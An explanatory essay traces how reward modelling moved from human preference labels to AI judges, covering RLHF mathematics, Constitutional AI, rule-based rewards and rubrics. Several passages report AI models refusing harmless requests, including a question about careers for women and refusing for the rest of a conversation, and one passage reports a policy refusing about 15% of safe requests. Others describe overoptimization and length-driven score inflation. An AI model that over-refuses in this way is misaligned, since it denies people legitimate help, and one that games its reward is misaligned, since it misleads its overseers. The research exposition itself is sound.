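# Why reward modelling moved from human labels to AI judgment, 2020 to 2025: the competing explanations

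## What is a reward model, and where does a judge's opinion enter it?

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's answers, giving higher scores to the answers a judge would be likely to prefer. During training, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In 2020 the judges were people whom AI companies paid to compare answers. By 2025 other AI models did much of the judging. Researchers and developers have explained the change in several ways: AI labels cost less and arrive sooner, reward models fitted to human labels become unreliable when language models are trained hard against them, people struggle to check the answers, simple comparisons became inadequate for long reasoning and multi-step tasks, AI judges improved, and companies wanted a written standard they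 could revise.

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A developer can then fine-tune it to imitate good answers that people have written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, pointed out a weakness of this imitation: the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. Comparisons provide information that imitation lacks, since people can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

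### From a comparison to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. A developer takes a prompt, samples two answers, and asks a person which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label. For the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors did the labelling. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had them rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

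Next the developer fits the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model they had already fine-tuned and added a layer that outputs a single number. The link between two such numbers and a choice comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the judge will choose A. Fitting compares this prediction with the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Fitting adjusts the model to lower the average loss over thousands of pairs.

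Only the gap between scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. That is why both OpenAI teams shifted their scores until human-written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Lambert argues that real preferences are sometimes circular in this way, and that they change during labelling and mix honesty, tone, length and taste. These limits apply whether the labels come from people or from AI.

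A plain choice between two answers also discards how strong the preference was. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked labellers to grade how much better their chosen answer was, and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap in scores for the clearer pairs. A reward model only approximates its judges' opinions, and this one matched them least often where they were least sure. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, it picked the labeller's choice in 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better" and in only 54.7% of the near-ties.

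### Training against the score

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. In the last step of RLHF the policy answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training pushes up, averaged over prompts x and the policy's answers y, is

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

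π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the same model assigned to it before reinforcement learning began. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term is therefore called the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

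The penalty lowers the reward for answers that the starting model would rarely have written. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models. At that value, if training has made each token in a 200-token answer twice as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.01 × 200 × log 2, or about 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between A and B in the example above. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its answers close to the kind on which they had fitted the reward model. When answers move far from that kind, training can lead to overoptimization, in which the score rises while true quality falls.

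### Why labels go stale

The KL penalty slows the policy's drift but cannot stop it, because the policy can only improve by changing what it writes. A reward model fitted to older answers then has to score kinds of answers that were not in its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this problem formally. If the reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere, fitting makes it accurate on the answers that labellers saw, at the expense of others. Once the policy starts writing those other answers, the reward model's errors on them begin to affect training. The paper concludes that standard RLHF may never reach the policy that people would rate highest, even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training.

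To keep its reward model accurate, Meta collected labels in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning its labellers compared answers from the latest version of the model. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without exposure to the new answers. Such labels are called on-policy data. In reinforcement learning proper, the term means data from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that it is used more loosely here and includes answers from models closely related to the current one.

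How much on-policy data a developer needs is less certain than the practice suggests. Lambert cites research that supports using it but concedes that the need "is not well documented", and OpenAI took most of its InstructGPT comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A developer can also update a reward model without new labels. In an experiment on when a model should refuse a request, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapted an old reward model to the latest policy's unlabelled answers, and the policy improved faster as a result. Developers who do rely on new labels have to keep collecting them, because every round of training produces new answers that a person or a machine has to compare.

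### Who taught the scorer its standard?

During the last step of RLHF, a reward model scores the answers and no person reads them. InstructGPT's reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, was trained on contractors' rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts. It then scored every answer to the 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning, which had no human labels. So even when the labels came from humans, a model was the immediate judge during training. The change between 2020 and 2025 concerns whose judgments the reward model was trained on.

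A reward model learns from the judgments of researchers as well as those of labellers. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary "according to our judgments" and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the results. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers also had pages of guidance, which Lambert calls "the spec that actually shapes the labels". In both projects, researchers put their standard into written instructions, paid labellers applied it, and the reward model learned it from their labels. AI can be used at several of these steps.

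### Where an AI judge can take over

The smallest change is to replace the human labeller with an AI judge, a language model asked to compare or score answers. The judge reads both answers and supplies the preference label, and the developer fits a reward model with the same formula as before. This is the original form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-generated data for RLHF was Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which the judge applies written principles.

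Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. Random mistakes by 40 contractors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. If one AI judge prefers long answers, that preference recurs throughout the dataset, and the reward model learns it in training. The rule is only approximate, because people share biases too, such as preferring long or flattering answers.

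A developer can also skip the fitted reward model and have the AI judge score answers during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, used this method as a baseline. The policy, a small open model, generated 16 answers to each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, was the reward. This method has no stored labels to become outdated, because the judge scores each new answer directly, but the judge may still be wrong about unfamiliar kinds of answers. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge, and others train one for the job. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, can also serve as the judge.

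With a bare rating out of ten, the standard stays hidden inside the judge. A rubric brings it into the open as a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or domain. The AI judge marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two, earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. In a second version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark. This did not require tuning the weights, and it worked better overall.

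The written criteria made a large difference on a held-out part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained on overall marks with a rubric scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for the policy trained on bare ratings. HealthBench itself grades by rubric, so the comparison favors the policy trained with one. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over bare ratings was at most 7%.

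AI can also write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, divides the methods into those that rely on human experts, on AI models, or on both. HealthBench is in the first group, since 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues instead had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and training on the AI-written rubrics worked about as well as training on the physicians' (35.9% against 34.8%). However, the OpenAI models had a reference answer to work from, so their rubrics still drew on an outside standard. Without the reference answer, the result fell to 32.0%.

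A developer can give any of these jobs to AI and leave the others to people. Physicians may write a rubric that an AI judge applies, or an AI model may both write the rubric and apply it. Evidence that AI does one job well is only weak evidence that it does the others well.

### Judgment and verification

All these arrangements rest on a person's or a model's opinion of quality, whereas a verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. As *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses, the method needs a ground truth to check against, which largely confines it to tasks with well-defined targets.

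Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward fits the rubric formula as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. But a verifiable reward uses a program to check the answer, where a rubric uses an AI model's judgment. Once the solution or the tests exist, no preference affects the program's result. A developer who replaces a reward model with code tests has therefore moved away from human labels without moving to AI judgment.

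Automatic checks can produce preference labels. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer samples one poem with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, and code can confirm which poem complies. The pair can then go into the training data alongside pairs that people have judged. But the code checks only the first letter of each sentence, and which poem is better remains a matter of opinion.

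## What changed between 2020 and 2025, and for whom?

The move from human labellers to AI judges happened at different times for different tasks. Companies began using AI to judge safety in late 2022, and open developers and academics began using it to judge everyday chat quality in 2023. Automatic checks largely took over the grading of mathematics and code. Some large companies kept paying people to compare answers throughout the period.

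### Safety moves first

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. Two years later, OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers judged a much wider range of requests, some on sensitive topics. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the labellers put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. OpenAI left the conflict between these aims to later work.

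In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had an AI model supply all the harmlessness labels by applying short written principles. They then trained one reward model on both sets of labels.

OpenAI described a looser arrangement three months later in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). People still supplied the feedback for the main reward model. On safety-related prompts, GPT-4 also used a human-written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. This classification contributed to the reward.

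OpenAI researchers later separated the judging of helpfulness and safety completely. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data. For safety, a language model answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained a short apology or criticised the user. The researchers added a weighted sum of the results directly to the reward. They labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the language model's prompts.

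### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta relied on people for both tasks. For the Llama 2 models of July 2023, it collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, almost 22 times as many as OpenAI had released in 2020. According to *Llama 2*, Meta collected the labels in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it brought in more annotators and they worked faster. The last three batches made up 45% of the total. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model as the labels came in, and the reward models were still becoming more accurate with more data at the end.

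The comparisons also became harder to make. As the models improved, labellers marked many more pairs as nearly tied, because they were often choosing between two good answers.

Meta also tested GPT-4 as a judge by asking it to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's labellers on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs, compared with 63.2% and 64.5% for Meta's own reward models. Meta's models had an advantage because Meta had trained them on labels collected in the same way. GPT-4 still beat the two public reward models in the comparison, without any training for the task. In mid-2023, a company that already had a million labels could gain a measurable advantage by using them, while a team without labels could do better with GPT-4 than with the public reward models.

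### Open developers borrow GPT-4's opinions

*UltraFeedback* (October 2023) gave such teams a dataset in which GPT-4, instead of human labellers, had scored four answers to each prompt. A reward model trained only on these scores beat the open alternatives at predicting human preferences by over six points on average. It was less accurate than Meta's reward model, which was much larger and had not been released.

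In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. Lambert also credits it with starting the spread of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Hugging Face soon used both to train its Zephyr model.

### A model that marks its own answers

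In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University also removed the separate judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, they had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and score them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples from the public Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of scoring. An earlier version of the model wrote the scoring examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

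In each round the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each out of five, adding points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. Because its scores varied, it scored every answer three times and took the average. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and DPO on those pairs produced the next version of the model. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

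With GPT-4 as judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the first round to 20.4% after the second. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had built from the same base model using its 1.4 million human comparisons, won 13.9%. The gain may partly reflect length, because the model's answers became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a known link between length and estimated quality. They also found steady improvement when they judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, but they did not test safety.

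The model also became a better judge, mostly before self-training began. Its agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs rose from 65.1% to 78.7% when the researchers added the marking examples, which they had filtered using human rankings. Two rounds of self-training added another three points.

The gains were smaller in mathematics, code and reasoning. On MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten, scores rose from 3.83 to 4.17 in those subjects and from 8.55 to 9.10 in the rest. A year later, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) noted that existing self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics and proposed having the model judge each step of a solution.

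### Meta keeps its labellers

Meta still used human comparisons to train the reward model for Llama 3.1, its largest language models to date, which it released six months after the self-rewarding experiment. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new labels. Annotators held conversations with the models and compared two answers at each turn. They could then edit the better answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers.

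About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English, 7% coding, 5% other languages, and 6% reasoning and tools. Meta published these shares but not the total number of comparisons. It said that training the reward model to give wider score gaps to clearer pairs, a refinement from Llama 2, brought diminishing returns as the data grew. This suggests the dataset was larger than Llama 2's, but not by how much.

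AI judges worked alongside the annotators, mainly as filters. Meta used Llama 3 to rate candidate examples for fine-tuning, and kept those that either Llama 3 or the reward model rated highly. The two often disagreed, and Meta found that using both caught more of the good examples than either did alone. For code, earlier versions of Llama 3 marked each answer for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with full marks. At first this lowered benchmark scores, because the filter removed too many of the difficult problems.

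Meta used different methods for other tasks. It ran generated code against tests. In mathematics, it kept solutions that reached the right answer and trained reward models to spot faulty steps. To teach the use of tools such as search engines, it relied on human annotators, who judged each message separately. For very long documents, it used mostly AI-generated examples because it considered having people read and annotate so much text largely impractical.

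### People as teachers of the judges

Human comparisons remained in use after 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a human-annotated dataset from Nvidia covering a range of tasks and languages. Lambert reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models used a mix of AI feedback and human preference data from the labelling company Scale AI.

By then developers had also begun using human labels to train AI judges. They usually train a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its verdict, by rewarding it when the verdict matches an existing preference label. But a judge with only two choices can be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, found that when leading models picked the correct answer, 20–30% of their critiques were flawed. The researchers therefore also rewarded judges whose critiques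 resembled those written by people, and the judges became more accurate. Because human critiques are expensive to collect, they trained another model to predict how closely a judge's critique would match a human one.

### The record by date and task

The table below lists the works by publication date. A dash means the work describes no separate judge or reward for the task.

| Date | Work | Who judged chat quality? | Who judged safety? | What rewarded reasoning? |
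|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues (OpenAI) | People, for summaries only | – | – |
| Mar 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI) | People | The same people, with helpfulness first | – |
| Dec 2022 | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | People | AI, applying written principles | – |
| Mar 2023 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI) | People | People, plus AI applying a rubric | – |
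| Jul 2023 | *Llama 2* (Meta) | People | People | – |
| Oct 2023 | *UltraFeedback* (open dataset) | AI (GPT-4) | – | – |
| Jan 2024 | Yuan and colleagues (Meta and NYU) | The policy itself | – | The policy itself, with small gains |
| Jul 2024 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta) | People, with AI filtering other training data | Mainly people | Code tests, answer checks and step-by-step reward models, mostly as filters |
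| Nov 2024 | Mu and colleagues (OpenAI) | People | AI, applying detailed rules | – |
| May 2025 | *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Nvidia) | People | – | – |
| Jan 2026 | Wang and colleagues (Alibaba) | AI judges trained on human labels and critiques | – | – |

For chat quality, an open dataset and an academic collaboration switched to AI labels while Meta and Nvidia were still collecting human ones. For safety, two of the leading commercial laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, switched early. When training a single model, both also had people judge helpfulness and AI judge safety. A company's overall budget or technical skill cannot by itself explain that division, because the company had the same budget and skill for both tasks.

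Training for reasoning changed differently. The early projects rewarded reasoning, if at all, through general comparisons of answers. Llama 3 added tests and answer checks, and in 2025 DeepSeek-R1 relied on automatic checks for mathematics and code. Lambert dates the growth of AI feedback in this kind of training to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to questions that a program could not check. One result was rubrics, which Moonshot's Kimi K2 used to judge its own answers.

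Some recent AI supervision does not involve a verdict at all. In on-policy distillation, a stronger "teacher" model reads what the policy has written and gives its own probability for each token. The training signal for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_policy(token)

which is positive where the teacher finds the token more likely than the policy did. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. A model trained this way can pick up preferences that the teacher once learned from human labels, without anyone collecting a new label for it.

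### What the record leaves out

The table shows publication dates, which may be long after developers changed their methods. It also has little information about the most capable models. Lambert wrote in 2026 that "the exact balance between human and AI preference data" in the latest models is unknown. At that time, no developer had released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them.

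Contracts are part of the reason little is public about who buys human labels. Lambert reports that labelling companies' default terms often forbid buyers from publishing what they build with the data. The companies' customer lists are also unreliable, because some have named customers they never worked with. Many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of buying human labels.

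The public record probably makes the move to AI labels look more complete than it was, because teams that use AI labels can usually describe and release them, while companies that buy human labels have contractual and commercial reasons not to disclose them. Lambert writes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably. Lambert knows open development first-hand, having led the report on Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but is describing the frontier laboratories from outside.

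### Four tests for an explanation

The record is patchy enough to fit many explanations. Four questions help to separate them. Did the proposed cause come before the change? Did developers give it as a reason? Did those most affected by it switch to AI judgment first? Does an experiment isolate its effect?

Dates can rule out an explanation. GPT-4's release in March 2023 could have led open developers to adopt AI labels that autumn, but it cannot explain what Anthropic published in December 2022. A condition that stayed the same is also a weak explanation for a change, unless something else made it matter more. People were already slow to label answers in 2020, so their slowness alone cannot explain why chat labelling shifted in 2023. Dates are less decisive when developers expect a problem, since they may act before it arrives.

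Stated reasons are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of why researchers adopted a method. Researchers usually finalise an introduction after they know the results, and they write it to persuade readers that the method is worth having. They have little reason to mention, for instance, that they could not get a labelling contract. They may also give several reasons at once. Bai and colleagues list four motives for a single method without showing which was decisive. In a footnote, they add that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but left human labels out of the harmlessness data because they wanted to demonstrate the technique. We can therefore infer little from that choice about what Anthropic thought best for a product.

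A company's researchers also don't necessarily decide how it trains its products. Yuan and colleagues argued that human performance might become a bottleneck for reward models, yet Meta later trained Llama 3 with human comparisons. A stated reason deserves more weight when it explains a specific choice in a released model. Meta's remark about long documents, for example, explains why the company used AI-generated data for that task while paying annotators for others.

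Poorer teams moved to AI judgment first on chat quality, as we would expect if a shortage of money drove the change. But those teams also had less access to labelling companies, which Lambert says favour large budgets and well-known customers, so comparing developers cannot separate the two causes. Comparing tasks within one company avoids some of this difficulty, since the company has the same resources for each.

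An experiment that changes one thing at a time can separate causes more clearly. To test AI labels against human ones, researchers would need to keep the base model, prompts and training method the same and change only the judge. The self-rewarding model and Llama 2 Chat shared a base model but differed in prompts and training methods, and of the two, only Llama 2 Chat was trained specifically for safety, by Meta, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the judge. Even a well-controlled experiment shows only what effect a cause can have. Its result could have influenced a developer's decision in 2023 only if the result, or some earlier sign of it, was available by then.

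## Did developers want a written standard they could change without relabelling?

The first well-documented switch to AI labels came after Anthropic changed its mind about how its models should refuse requests. In 2022 it had tens of thousands of human judgments about harmful answers, but a model trained on them refused too much. Its researchers now wanted a model that would decline a harmful request and explain why. They could pay people to judge again under new instructions, or write down the new standard and have a model apply it. Constitutional AI took the second approach. If developers adopted AI judges because they could change a written standard without collecting new human labels, the switch should have come first where standards change often and are easy to put into words.

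### Labels that rewarded refusal

Anthropic described its human data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, and the reward model learned to prefer the other. Anthropic gathered about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. It largely left workers to their own intuitions about harm, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. But early in the project, about 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. Researchers and workers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time.

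Bai and colleagues described the instruction differently in December. They wrote that they had asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, and added in a footnote that asking for the more harmful one may have caused the problem. A flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so under either instruction it beats a thoughtful reply that engages with the subject but includes something harmful. The resulting model often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation. For example, when asked about the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond.

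In April Anthropic still expected to fix the evasiveness with better human data. It recommended that other developers have workers choose the replies that moved a conversation in a good direction. By December Bai and colleagues had rewritten the instructions, telling workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. But the new instructions applied only to tests of finished models. The harmlessness labels available for training had been collected earlier, under the old instructions.

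The two standards differed enough to give contradictory results. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the model trained on human labels scored lower on harmlessness late in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. But its harmfulness score fell steadily when measured by another model, which predicted how harmful a crowdworker would rate a whole conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. The model was getting better at behaviour that the old labels rewarded but Anthropic no longer wanted.

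### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would go along with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harm, of which crowdworkers had written 42,496 and a language model the rest. After each answer, they asked the model to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite it. Under one principle, the model had to look for anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal; under another, it had to judge whether the answer was suitable for young children. Each prompt went through four rounds, with a new draw each time. In the paper's example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its answer to advise against this as an invasion of privacy. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model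 on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The fine-tuned model next wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge chose between them. The judge, usually a plain pretrained model, was given the conversation, the answers marked A and B, some worked examples, and one of 16 principles for comparing answers. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers rescaled the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B" to add up to 1 and used the result as the label, so a 70% preference for A became a label of 0.7. These soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only which answer won.

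In a variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually committed it to one answer, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how strong that limit is. A label p asks the reward model for a score gap of

r(A) − r(B) = log[p / (1 − p)]

A label of 0.99 trains the reward model to score two responses 4.6 points apart, while a label of 0.6 trains it to score them only 0.4 points apart. Without the limit on labels, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

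The researchers trained one reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then used the same reinforcement learning as in RLHF. People still wrote the principles and the worked examples.

### What the tests compared

Crowdworkers then made 10,274 comparisons of the finished models for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. At any given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than the model trained on human harmlessness labels. They were "virtually never evasive". On the career question, the constitutional model encouraged women to follow any career they were passionate about and named several fields.

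This is good evidence for the method as a whole and weaker evidence for AI labels. One model was trained on human labels made under the old instruction, while the other was trained on AI labels made under new principles and also went through the rounds of self-revision. Crowdworkers graded both by the new instruction. The researchers did not train a third model on fresh human labels collected under the new instruction, which they would have needed to separate the effect of using AI labels from the effect of changing the standard.

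It is also unclear how much of the reduction in evasive answers came from the written standard. None of the 16 principles for comparing answers mentions evasion, though a few favour answering, for example by asking for the response that answers the query in a friendlier way. Much of the improvement may have come from the self-revision stage, since the revised answers were already rarely evasive.

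Bai and colleagues had also checked whether language models could judge answers, using 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had ranked. Models could already pick the better answer in more than 90% of the 221 older pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where an evasive answer should rank lower. The test compared reward models fitted to several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered it as multiple choice. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest language models, which had 52 billion parameters, scored close to the reward models, and the trend suggested that larger ones would match them. The test probably favoured the language models somewhat, because human labels that had rewarded evasion would lower the reward models' scores on the new questions.

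### Four motives, and where money comes in

Bai and colleagues list four motives: to use AI to help supervise other AI ("scaling supervision", in case people can't keep up with more capable systems), to end evasive answers, to make the model's governing principles more transparent, and to shorten the wait when the objective changes. The written principles are 16 sentences that anyone can read. By contrast, they argue, tens of thousands of labels reveal little about the aims of training even when published, because nobody can take in their combined effect.

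The researchers' list of four motives covers cost only indirectly. Under the first, they suggest that AI supervision may be more efficient than collecting human feedback, and under the last, they mention saving time. Anthropic was more direct in *Claude's Constitution*, a 2023 post for general readers about the principles behind its chatbot Claude. It wrote that having people review even some of a model's outputs takes time and resources that many researchers lack. It also gave a reason missing from the list of four, which was to spare workers from reading disturbing text.

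The fourth motive depends most on the expense of judging the same kind of answer again. A company that can afford its first set of labels may still not want to replace them every time it changes its written standard. With Constitutional AI, the labels still need replacing when a principle changes, but an AI judge can compare the pairs again, so the developer doesn't have to brief annotators and wait for them before retraining the reward model and the policy.

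Anthropic used this flexibility early, when some constitutional models became preachy and harsh after too much training. Bai and colleagues reworded the principles in response, and three of the 16 for comparing answers discourage the judge from choosing responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. Anthropic wrote that if a model does something its developers dislike, "you can typically try to write a principle to discourage it". The evidence that this worked is thin, because Bai and colleagues describe the improvement as qualitative and give no measurements.

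### Sparrow had rules and human judges

A developer can want written rules and still pay people to apply them. Three months before Constitutional AI, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Human raters each received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rater's verdict from the conversation and the text of the rule. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the raters' attempts.

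Humans judged whether Sparrow followed the rules, so each rule needed its own labels. To protect raters from unpleasant work, DeepMind collected less data on certain sensitive rules. Training did not help with several of these, including the rules against stereotypes and insults, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that the shortage of data was one reason. Raters also disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and some of the rules were ambiguous.

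Anthropic later included eleven principles inspired by Sparrow's rules in Claude's constitution, and an AI judge applied them without new human labels for each one. Anthropic could add a principle by writing a sentence and running the judge again, without the extra sessions with human raters that a new Sparrow rule required. Sparrow already had written rules but relied on human raters, so wanting a written standard was not enough to bring in AI judges.

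### OpenAI turns instructions into rewards

OpenAI cited Sparrow as related work when it described the rule-based reward models used to train GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 itself applied the written rubric without further training, so OpenAI could edit the rubric without collecting labels. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 sometimes behaved badly on prompts where "instructions to labelers were underspecified".

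Mu and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2024 that human safety data goes out of date as models improve and people use them in new ways, and that keeping it current is slow and expensive. In one of their examples, the instructions left a gap, and some annotators ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country. Correcting a preference like that often means labelling the data again.

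OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, its public announcement of the method, gives the same reason and adds that the company had used such rewards since launching GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini. This links the reason to released models, but the announcement also mentions savings, and it is still unclear how OpenAI weighed those against ease of updating.

Mu and colleagues point out that the detailed rules and examples researchers write for annotators are well suited to a language model's prompt. OpenAI therefore already had a written standard, and began giving it to a language model instead of annotators.

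Their experiment comes closer than Anthropic's to comparing human and AI judgment under the same standard. Annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months rated answers from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. One model learned from those ratings, and another from AI-applied rules based on the same policies. Researchers then graded both models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

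| Safety training added to helpfulness training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| AI-applied rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab / (a + b), so a low value for either one pulls it down. Human labels produced the safest model, but that model refused about 15% of safe requests. AI-applied rules are better if the two kinds of mistake matter equally, but a developer who feared harmful answers much more than needless refusals could reasonably prefer human labels.

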